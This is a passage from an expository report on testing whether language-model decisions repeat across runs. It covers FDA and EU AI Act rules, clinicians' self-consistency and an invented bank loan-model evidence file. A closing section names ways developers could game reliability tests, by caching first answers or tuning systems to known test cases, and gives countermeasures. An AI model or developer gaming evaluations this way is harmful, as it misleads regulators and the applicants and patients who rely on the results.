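| Paraphrase | "My chest feels tight" becomes "I have tightness in my chest" | The same advice |
| Input order | The patient mentions her age before her symptoms instead of after | The same advice |
| Long conversation | The symptom comes after thirty messages about diet | The same advice |

In this report's terms, the first test measures repeatability and the other three mostly measure input robustness. The results need to be read together because answers to paraphrased messages also vary from run to run, just as answers to identical messages do. If the advice differs in 10% of paraphrased pairs and 6% of identical pairs, the wording accounts for only about four percentage points.

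None of the four tests deliberately changes the server, the access route or the day, although a metrologist would expect a reproducibility test to change them. This could matter, because Suzuki found labels that stayed the same within each day but changed between days.

The FDA proposes no limit on how often the answers may differ. Manufacturers would set their own acceptance criteria before testing, and riskier functions would need stronger evidence. Covington notes that the agency doesn't specify how much scrutiny each part of the risk grid would bring. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that acceptance criteria normally come from design inputs, the written requirements that a device must meet, and that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write these for a device whose outputs vary.

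A manufacturer can write a testable repeatability requirement for a chatbot if it separates the wording from the decision. The requirement could let the phrasing vary freely but allow the recommended level of care to differ in at most 1% of pairs of runs with the same input. For patients with signs of a heart attack, it could require emergency advice on every test run. Setting these limits would take clinical judgement, but an evaluator could test whether the chatbot meets them.

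#### When the examiner also varies

Testing these systems requires judging whether two differently worded replies give the same advice. The FDA is open to using a language model for this, provided it is as independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer as a human expert would have to be. Innolitics welcomes the idea because human reviewers are expensive.

A model that grades the replies may itself be inconsistent. If the chatbot changes its advice in 5% of pairs, and the grader misjudges 3% of pairs whether or not the replies agree, the measured disagreement rate will be 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03, or nearly 8%. The manufacturer can estimate how much the grader's errors affect this rate by having it grade the same replies several times and having clinicians check a sample. But if the grader consistently misses a certain kind of difference, only the clinicians will find it.

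### What to leave until after release

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring options are to repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in inputs or performance. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before release covers only one version of the system and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar flexibility for other devices but has been reluctant to grant it in practice.

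The argument for waiting is much stronger for evidence that only real use can provide, such as how patients describe their symptoms and whether they follow the advice, than it is for repeated runs. Repeated runs need no patients and cost little, so a manufacturer has no good reason to leave them until after release. Monitoring real conversations is a poor substitute because each conversation happens only once, and a reviewer never sees the answer that another run would have given.

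By October, the public had submitted more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varying. The Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to assess performance on specific tasks instead of general "competency," and wants evaluations to identify where a system is and isn't reliable. Reporting a disagreement rate for each task would directly meet that request. Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them, as Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

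### When the foundation model changes

A manufacturer normally decides when to change its device, but if the device calls a foundation model over the internet, the model's developer may update the model before the manufacturer decides to change the device. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. It suggests rerunning the original benchmarks on the modified device, possibly under a predetermined change control plan.

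Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether rerunning stored cases every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change. The answer depends heavily on repeatability. If a system were fully repeatable, a single changed answer would be enough to reveal a change. But if each of 200 stored cases had an 8% chance of departing from its usual answer on any run, about 16 answers would differ on an ordinary night. To keep false alarms to about one a year, the manufacturer would have to ignore any night with fewer than 28 differences. If an update then raised the rate to 12%, the check would have only a 22% chance of detecting it on the first night and about an 82% chance within a week.

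A nightly check can only find a change after it has happened. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes would provide better protection, but only until the developer retires that version, so the manufacturer also needs to test the replacement before it reaches patients.

The FDA's other idea is a master file, a confidential record that a model's developer would submit to the agency. A device manufacturer could, with permission, refer to the file without seeing its contents. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the file is needed because manufacturers have limited access to information about the foundation model, which may determine when a device refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running. According to Innolitics, the file could describe the model's architecture,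 the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates.

For repeatability, the most useful additions would be how the developer batches requests, which hardware it uses, and whether it offers a deterministic mode. But a master file could not provide the device's disagreement rate, because that also depends on the manufacturer's instructions and the patients' questions. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose what they know.

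### How often doctors contradict themselves

Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The device's repeatability could be compared with that of clinicians too, since a doctor who examined the same case again might also reach a different conclusion.

Jackson and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Diagnostic Reproducibility* by asking 49 US pathologists to interpret the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (early cancers confined to the milk ducts), but for only 53% of cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it).

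Radiologists can be inconsistent too. In *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation* (2010), Abujudeh and colleagues had three experienced radiologists reread scans without seeing the original reports. When they reread their own scans, 32% of the new reports differed in a major way from the originals. Some of these differences may reflect what a radiologist chose to mention, since a free-text report can vary more than a fixed list of diagnoses.

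Simpler questions produce more consistent answers. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*, Gulshan and colleagues (2016) showed some photographs to the same eye specialists more than once. The specialists agreed with their own earlier judgement on whether the patient needed a referral about 94% of the time. Their 6% disagreement rate is within the range of about 5% to 12% that recent language models mostly showed on labelling tasks. IDx-DR's precision study found a disagreement rate of 0.8%, although each repeat used a new photograph.

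These figures come from different cases, so they don't justify ranking the machines against the doctors. A fair comparison requires both to judge the same cases, because the mix of cases can substantially change the human figure. The pathologists in Jackson's study would contradict themselves about 28% of the time on a set of biopsies with equal numbers of invasive cancers and atypias, but 10% of the time if only 5% were atypias and the rest invasive cancers.

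The timing of repeat tests also favours the machine. Researchers wait months before showing a doctor the same slide again so that she won't remember it, and her standards may shift in that time, whereas a model's repeated runs usually take place within minutes. To match the conditions of Jackson's study, an evaluator would have to retest the device nine months later, by which time its developer might have replaced the model.

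### Whether matching a doctor is enough

A manufacturer could argue that its device should only have to be as consistent as the clinician it assists or replaces. This is a strong argument. If doctors change their advice on 15% of a set of cases and an equally accurate device changes its advice on 5%, refusing the device because it isn't perfectly repeatable would leave patients with less consistent advice.

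One reply extends Creel and Hellman's point about lenders that share an algorithm. A doctor's mistakes affect her own patients, while a model's can affect patients at every clinic that uses it. Suppose 1,000 of a million patients have an unusual form of a disease. If doctors miss it 20% of the time, 200 patients go undiagnosed, and a second doctor judging independently would catch 160 of them. If a widely used model always misses it, all 1,000 go undiagnosed, and a second clinic with the same model catches none. The extra 800 errors raise the overall error rate by only 0.08 percentage points, so the model could still look better than the doctors on average.

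This objection is important, but it concerns a shared error rather than variation between runs. A perfectly repeatable model would make that error most reliably. A developer can also correct a known error for every patient at once, which nobody can do for thousands of doctors. The objection is a reason to test rare groups of patients separately, not to set a stricter limit on the disagreement rate.

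The second reply is that a clinician can be questioned. A colleague can ask a pathologist which cells worried her, point to an area she overlooked and have her look again. She can also lose her licence. A model can produce an explanation, but the explanation is more generated text, and another run might give an equally fluent one for the opposite conclusion. Doctors sometimes rationalise their decisions too, but they remain responsible for them after giving their reasons, which is why the providers' demand that developers take responsibility matters.

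An evaluator can test a model's consistency far more thoroughly than a pathologist's, because the model can judge the same slide a hundred times without remembering it. Human consistency is therefore a sensible minimum for a device, provided both have judged the same cases, but it is a poor target when the manufacturer could do better at little cost, for example by hosting the model itself with batch-invariant software. Patients gain nothing from such avoidable variation, even if their doctors vary more.

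### What the EU AI Act means by consistent performance

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those used to detect fraud. They also include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess under EU device law, a requirement that applies to most diagnostic software.

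Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't require them to state a disagreement rate.

The most natural reading of that sentence is that performance should hold steady over time, so a system that is 90% accurate at launch shouldn't fall to 80% two years later. On this reading, individual answers could vary freely. The lottery system described earlier, which approves every applicant with probability 0.6, would have roughly the same accuracy every month, so it would fail for poor accuracy rather than inconsistency.

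Two other provisions support a broader reading. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, and opposite decisions on the same file are inconsistencies in the ordinary sense. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that a system performs consistently "for its intended purpose". The purpose of a credit system is to assess a particular person, so a system that finds her creditworthy at 10:00 but not at 10:30 hasn't served that purpose consistently, even if its monthly accuracy stays the same.

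The Act probably allows some variation in answers, because Article 9 calls for testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. But a provider that has never run the same case twice would struggle to show that its system performs consistently in any sense that matters to an applicant. The Act is better read as requiring the provider to measure the variation, set a limit suited to the system's purpose and justify it. It leaves the choice of limit to the provider, much as the FDA's paper does.

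A notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries authorise to assess products, would review the repeatability evidence for most AI medical devices. But the provider of a credit system generally assesses its own compliance, so an outsider might see its evidence only if a regulator asked for it.

### Logs and explanations

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents for certain biometric systems but not for credit or medical systems, so a provider of those systems could keep useful logs that lack some of the information a replay would need.

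Providers of AI systems and deployers, meaning the organisations that use them, must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires. In the US, Regulation B makes lenders keep a consumer's application for much longer, 25 months. If a patient learned of a wrong result a year later, the log might no longer exist unless medical device law or another rule required someone to keep it.

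Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. Someone can ask a bank to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and it overlaps with the GDPR right that the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

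Like a refusal letter under Regulation B, an honest account of the system's role would sometimes have to mention that chance affected the decision. A bank that hadn't measured how much the system's answers varied couldn't give a full explanation.

Patients have less protection because Article 86 covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and emergency triage but not medical devices in general. A patient sent home from an emergency department based on triage software's output could therefore request an explanation under this article, but a patient with a negative result from a retinal screening device could not. GDPR rights might still help the screened patient if the decision was fully automated.

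### Model updates under the Act

The Act requires some of the information that the FDA would collect voluntarily. Developers of general-purpose AI models must give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A supplier of components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. A device manufacturer could use that agreement to secure notice of updates and time to compare the old and new versions.

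Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA's predetermined change control plans take a similar approach.

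Whether replacing a foundation model is a substantial modification depends on its effects, so the provider needs evidence about both versions. Comparing accuracy scores won't be enough, since equally accurate models can decide individual cases differently. The provider should also run each version more than once. If two runs of the old version differ on 8% of cases, a 9% difference between the versions may be weak evidence that the update changed anything. The same 9% would be striking if the old version's answers never varied.

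### Standards and dates

The Act contains no test method for consistency and relies on harmonised standards for such details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, but only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards. Their planned standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is the natural place for a rule on repeated runs. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

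The delay was one reason for postponing the law itself. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, moved the start date of the requirements for credit scoring and other Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Separately, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise medical device law would stop the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

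Most systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could avoid Article 15 as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. If it relies on a commercial language model, it may have to change the design within a year or two because the developer could retire that language model.

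## An evidence file for a language model that decides loan applications

The FDA's discussion paper and the EU's AI Act both leave the provider to decide how much a system's answers may vary. To defend its choice, the provider needs an evidence file that states a claim about the system and describes the tests that support it. In the example file described here, the bank, its samples and its limits are invented, but the published studies are real.

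The bank's language model decides 100,000 applications for small loans a year. It sends approvals and refusals itself, and nobody reads an application unless the applicant complains. The model is open-weight, and the bank runs it on its own servers with batch-invariant software, so other loan applications processed at the same time shouldn't affect the result.

### The claim and the tests

The file opens with the claim that if the bank ran applications like last year's through the system twice, the two decisions would differ for at most 0.1% of applicants. At that rate, about 100 applicants a year would get a different answer on a second run. Recent language models usually changed about 5% to 12% of their decisions on labelling tasks. The same rates would change the decisions for about 5,000 to 12,000 of the bank's applicants. A bank that took a single sampled answer from a commercial API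 would therefore probably exceed the 0.1% limit.

The bank fixes its sample sizes and acceptance criteria before it tests anything.

| Test | Applications × runs | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 500 × 1 | Every output matches the record exactly |
| Representative applications | 3,000 × 2 | No decision changes |
| Borderline applications | 300 × 20 | No decision changes |
| Servers and days | 300 × 10 | No decision changes |
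| Rewording and reordering | 1,000 × 5 | At most 1% of the rewritten files get a different decision |
| Stated reasons | 500 × 2 | Correcting the stated problems leads to approval in at least 90% of cases |
| Accuracy | 2,000 × 1 | At least as accurate as the bank's old scorecard, overall and in each group |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisations could set minimum thresholds like these before moving an AI agent from a pilot into production. It also recommends stricter requirements for agents that act without human review, as this one does.

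### A frozen system that can replay its decisions

The bank first lists everything that could change a decision: the model's weights, the serving software and its settings, the type of GPU, the instructions, the lending policy and any documents the model retrieves. It stores a copy of each item and records its hash. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) calls such a collection an executable evidence bundle and argues that prompts and outputs alone are not enough.

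To demonstrate the problem, Han ran 32 invented financial cases through four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days, using the same instructions each time. The second release gave the same usual decision as the first in every case, but the third and fourth each matched the first in 29 of the 32. Every changed decision was more cautious than the original.

The evidence file should also record how the model calls are arranged. Han gave the same 32 cases to a small model at temperature zero, once as a single call and once as a chain of ten agents that passed reports to one another. Each version was consistent in its own decisions, but the two agreed on only 16 cases. A bank that split its loan model into several agents would in effect change its lending policy.

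To test the bundle, an evaluator installs it on a clean machine and reruns 500 decisions from a trial period. If any output differs from the record, something that affects decisions is missing from the list.

### Three thousand applications, each run twice

For the main test, the evaluator draws 3,000 applications at random from the past year and runs each one twice, once when the server is quiet and once when it is busy. If the true disagreement rate is d, the chance of no disagreements among n independent applications is (1 − d)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/d. Zero disagreements in 3,000 applications therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the disagreement rate.

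Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use it when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial.

Even a good system would often fail this test. With a true disagreement rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would produce at least one disagreement 78% of the time. A test of 10,000 applications that allowed up to four disagreements would be fairer. A system exactly at the limit would pass it about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.01% would almost always pass. The bank must also report every attempt, because a system at the limit would have a 14% chance of passing the 3,000-application test at least once in three tries.

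The calculation assumes that the applications are independent, and it can be far off when they aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a standard starting point for the statistics of language model tests, describes a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correct standard error there was three times the one that treated the questions as independent.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives a formula for widening the interval when there are V related cases from each source:

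widening factor = √(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, which was 0.74 in an example with mathematics problems written from templates. If the bank had produced its 3,000 files by writing three versions of each of 1,000 real applications, with the same correlation between versions, the files would carry about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. The upper bound would then rise from 0.1% to about 0.25%. For the same reason, the evaluator should include only one application from each household.

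A regulator may also see consistency scores in other forms. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. For yes-or-no decisions, this equals one minus twice the disagreement rate if p is the true probability of success. But estimating p from only five runs makes the system look more consistent than it is, on average. A system with a disagreement rate of 10% should score 0.80, but its expected score from five runs is 0.84. Using the share of pairs of runs that disagree as the disagreement rate avoids this bias.

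### Why more runs do not replace more cases

The bank could also reach 6,000 runs by running 300 applications 20 times each. Suppose the model decides 0.2% of applications at random, with equal odds of approval and rejection, and always gives the same decision on the rest. Two runs of the same application would then disagree 0.1% of the time on average. A sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none of the randomly decided applications, in which case no number of repeat runs will reveal the problem. With 3,000 applications run twice each, the chance of seeing no disagreements is only 5%.

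The same logic applies to averages such as accuracy or the approval rate. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variance between cases, W is the average variance between runs of one case, K is the number of runs per case and n is the number of cases. Adding runs per case shrinks only the term with W, while adding cases shrinks both terms. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for models that grade other models' answers.

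*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts for 16 models that attempted 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. When all 495 runs of a model were treated as independent, the confidence interval for its performance on new problems was about half as wide as it should have been. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would help more in a test with many close cases.

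*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending the same budget on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding more questions and then, once those ran out, adding new wordings of the instructions.

Some repetition is still necessary, because a single run can't reveal a disagreement. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per case. More runs make sense when each new case is expensive:

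best number of runs = √((W/B) × (cost of a case / cost of a run))

In their data, W/B was about 0.28. If a credit officer's judgement of an application costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per application is about five. But the bank already has last year's applications, and nobody has to judge them for the disagreement test, so it is better to run many applications twice each than fewer applications five times.

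### Borderline applications

A random sample contains few borderline applications, where a fault in the system is most likely to change a decision. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeatedly judged which of two answers was better on 29 tasks. They never changed their choice on many tasks, but changed it about half the time on a few. The bank therefore tests a separate sample of 300 borderline applications.

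To find applications that the model sometimes approves and sometimes refuses, the evaluator turns sampling on and runs a large number of applications several times. A few runs are not enough to identify them reliably. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes 65 requests that a DeepSeek model approved in 25% to 75% of four runs. In 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 stayed within that range. An applicant whom the model approves 95% of the time has a 19% chance of at least one refusal in four runs, and there may be many such applicants. The evaluator should therefore use new runs to confirm each application that got mixed decisions.

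Unanimous runs don't prove that a case is clear. If the model decides a case one way with probability 0.95, eight runs will all agree 66% of the time, even though two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time. The evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the less common decision at least once.

If the system reports a probability with each decision, the evaluator can find close cases faster. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade answers against a checklist, one model judged the same items five times. Its verdicts changed only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. This may not work for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because it may assign a probability near 1 to whichever conclusion it has reached, even in a close case.

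The evaluator then runs each of the 300 applications 20 times with the bank's normal settings. The bank reports the result separately because the overall rate can be low even when decisions on borderline applicants vary. If 2% of all applicants were borderline, and the decisions on their applications differed in 3% of pairs of runs while all other decisions stayed the same, the overall rate would be only 0.06%, which is within the bank's limit.

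### Servers, days and versions

The bank has servers in Dublin and Frankfurt, so the evaluator runs the borderline applications on both, once a day for five days. This follows the design of Suzuki's study of medical device documents.

Two runs would not be enough for this test. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 answers (5.4%) switched between correct and incorrect across two runs. Two runs couldn't show whether the models always varied that much or the service had performed badly during one of them. Ten runs show whether the changes are concentrated on one server or one day. The number of changes ranged from 0 for one model to 32 for another, so an average over several models is a poor guide to the bank's own model.

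A bank that used a commercial API would need more runs to detect rare changes in the model's decisions. Han requested a dated release of Claude Haiku at temperature zero, and its decision differed from the usual one in 1 of 320 runs. He notes that one case is too few to estimate a rate.

Version changes need a separate limit, since the bank may want a new model to decide some cases differently. The evaluator runs both versions on the same applications and counts the changes in each direction. Han retrained a conventional credit model on more data and tested both versions on 1,937 applications. A standard measure of how well the model ranked applicants barely changed, from 0.7901 to 0.7899, but 23 applicants got a different decision. At that rate, an update would change the decision for about 1,200 of the bank's 100,000 applicants. All 23 had scores close to a cutoff, so the borderline sample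 would be a sensitive test for changed decisions in a new version.

Using the same applications also makes the accuracy comparison more precise. In an example from Miller where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

### Rewording and reordering the file

The evaluator makes five altered copies of each of 1,000 applications. One copy gives monthly instead of yearly income, one puts the payslip after the bank statement, one paraphrases the purpose of the loan, one uses a different date format, and one has a new application number. A loan officer checks that none of the changes should affect the decision.

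*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5-9B on 30 questions about legal contracts. The model gave the same answers when the researchers repeated a request exactly. When they asked for the answers in a different order, it changed its answer to seven of the questions.

Rabanser and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 models, with five paraphrases of each task and changes such as reordered data fields. Most models handled the data changes and simulated technical faults well, but they varied widely in how well they handled paraphrases. The study compared overall accuracy before and after the changes, so newly right and newly wrong answers could cancel out. The bank should instead count the applicants whose decision changes.

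The 1% limit for files that differ only in formatting is ten times the limit for identical files. A regulator could reasonably ask why the bank accepts that 1,000 applicants a year might get a different answer because of a date format. The bank's best defence is that it can reduce this number by converting every file to a standard format before the model reads it. If it does, the evaluator should test the converted files as well.

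### Whether the stated reasons are true

Identical runs on the bank's system should give identical reasons, but a reworded file might get the same refusal for a different reason. The evaluator compares the factors cited, such as debt or time in a job, and ignores how the reasons are worded. Suzuki used a similar rule for quoted evidence, counting two quotations as the same if they came from overlapping passages in the same document.

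A language model can do this matching, but the result may depend on which model the evaluator picks. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of grading models accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the grading instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. The evaluator should use more than one model and have a person check a sample.

Consistent reasons can still be false, so the evaluator tests them by changing details in the application. Han did this with his original credit model, which had refused an applicant for several stated reasons. He changed one factor at a time, and each of three changes turned the refusal into a referral, as those reasons implied it would.

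The bank repeats this kind of test on 500 refusals. Suppose Dana Reed's letter cites only her debt. The evaluator lowers the debt to an acceptable level and reruns the file, and the model should now approve the loan. The evaluator then restores the debt and lengthens Dana's time in her job, which the letter didn't mention. If that change alone gets her the loan, the letter probably left out a principal reason, which Regulation B doesn't allow.

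### Accuracy and group differences

Han also found a system that was repeatable but useless. He gave 32 real credit applications to a small Llama model at temperature zero, five times each. Each application's output was identical in all five runs, but the model approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the conventional credit model had refused.

A model can also give the same wrong answer in every run. In the legal contract study, Qwen answered 20 of the 30 questions the same way in all twelve runs, but four of those 20 answers were wrong. To find such errors, the bank uses 1,500 past loans with known outcomes and 500 past refusals. Because the refusals have no known outcome, two credit officers judge them independently.

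The bank can't replace these cases with a public credit benchmark. NIST, the US standards institute, explains the statistics in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), which distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from "generalized accuracy" on the broader set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval, because other questions might have been harder or easier. But even the wider interval covers only questions like those in the benchmark. If the bank's customers are mostly seasonal workers and the benchmark contains mostly salaried ones, no statistical correction will make the benchmark result a reliable estimate of accuracy for the bank's customers.

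NIST recommends considering a regression model that separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, language models scored about 83% on average on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. Results on the same question were more consistent in the table set, but results varied less from question to question in the logic set. The bank could use the same method to check whether its language model's errors are concentrated in certain applications or spread more randomly.

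Each demographic group needs a large enough sample. If 10% of applicants are over 62, the main test includes about 300 of them, and even if it finds no disagreements among those 300, the group's disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1%. The accuracy sample would include about 200 of them, and if the measured accuracy were 85%, it could be off by about 5 percentage points either way. The bank should therefore include extra applications from small groups and weight the results when it calculates overall figures.

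### Logs and events that trigger a retest

For every run, the log records the exact input, the hashes of the frozen components, the server, the time, the decision, its probability if available, and the reasons. It must also record the model version that answered. In the study of checklist grading, the researchers requested the "latest" version of a model in their main requests and did not log which one they got. They found out only from a separate stability test on the same day.

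The probability is worth recording because it can reveal small changes that haven't yet affected a decision. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test of five hosted models that return a choice with a probability. Researchers sent each model the same 50 requests twice. Four made the same choice both times on every request, but the probabilities often changed. For one of the four, the average change was 0.014 and the largest was 0.07, enough to change the decision for an applicant near the cutoff.

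Han argues that a company should renew an AI system's authority whenever something important changes, not just on fixed dates. For this bank, such events would include:

- a change to the model, its instructions, the serving software or the GPUs
- a new lending policy or loan product
- a marked change in who applies, such as a doubling of self-employed applicants
- any disagreement between two identical runs in normal use

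After a small change such as a software update, the evaluator could first rerun the 300 borderline applications and carry out the full set of tests only if a decision changes. A new model or new instructions would require the full set.

### Voting, referral and deterministic serving

If the bank used a model whose decisions varied between runs, it could run the model several times on each application and take the majority decision. If the model approves an applicant with probability 0.8, a majority of five runs approves her with probability 0.94. But an applicant with a 0.5 probability of approval in a single run still has a 0.5 probability after voting, so voting doesn't help the people whose decisions are most arbitrary.

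The bank could instead run each application twice and refer it to a loan officer if the two decisions differ. An applicant whom the model approves with probability 0.95 would be referred 9.5% of the time. Both runs would refuse that applicant 0.25% of the time, and the officer would never see those cases. An applicant whom the model approves with probability 0.5 has a 50% chance of a referral, a 25% chance of an automatic approval and a 25% chance of an automatic refusal.

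The table compares the remedies for a hypothetical group of 100,000 applicants. The model gives each of 95,000 applicants the same answer every time, gives another 4,000 their usual answer 95% of the time, and is equally likely to approve or decline each of the other 1,000. The last column shows how many applicants would get opposite automatic decisions if they applied twice.

| Rule | Files referred a year | Opposite automatic decisions |
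|---|---|---|
| One run | 0 | 880 |
| Majority of five runs | 0 | About 510 |
| Two runs, with disagreements referred | 880 | About 140 |
| Five runs, with a referral unless all agree | About 1,840 | About 2 |
| Deterministic serving | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two rules meet the limit of 100. Requiring five runs to agree sends more than twice as many files to loan officers as the two-run rule, but almost no one would get an automatic decision that depended on chance. At 20 minutes per file, the officers would need about 610 hours a year. Their own decisions may vary too, so the bank should give some files to two officers.

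Deterministic serving achieves perfect repeatability without referrals, but it hides how close each case was. With a fixed seed, an applicant whom the model would approve on 95% of random runs has a 5% chance of a refusal that reapplying won't change. Temperature zero doesn't necessarily give her the more common answer either. Messing notes that always picking the most probable token can commit a model to an early reasoning step that doesn't reflect the range of answers it would otherwise give.

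Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. The lower temperature turns variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

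The bank can combine the two approaches by making each decision with deterministic software, then running the application five more times with sampling on and a different recorded seed each time. If any of the five answers differs from the decision, a loan officer reviews the file before the bank sends the decision letter. An auditor can replay every run, and the bank knows which decisions were close.

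### Cost and cheating

The tests in the file require 23,500 runs, which would take one GPU about five and a half days at 20 seconds per run. Running every application a second time would take about 23 days of GPU time a year, so the bank could check for disagreements continuously instead of relying on a sample. Five more sampled runs for each application would take about 116 days. The credit officers' judgements would probably cost more than the computing.

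However, more testing brings diminishing gains. In Messing's safety example, using three wordings and three grading models instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A much larger design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing recommends that evaluators run a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before spending the rest of the budget.

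Evaluators also disagree about whether repetition should be optional. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft of voluntary practices for testing language models that NIST published in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers behind the comment, several of whom worked on the agent reliability study, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because two models with the same accuracy may fail in different ways. One may always fail on the same tasks, so a developer can find and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Their argument is persuasive for a system that refuses loans on its own, especially because a second run costs so little.

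Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game reliability scores. A developer could cheat most easily on this file by storing the first answer and returning it on the second run. The researchers who tested the hosted decision models turned caching off for this reason, and the bank's evaluator should do the same. The evaluator can also check that the server generated new tokens each time, since returning a stored answer takes almost no computing. A developer might also tune the system to the test applications, so an outside evaluator should choose those applications after the bank has frozen the system.
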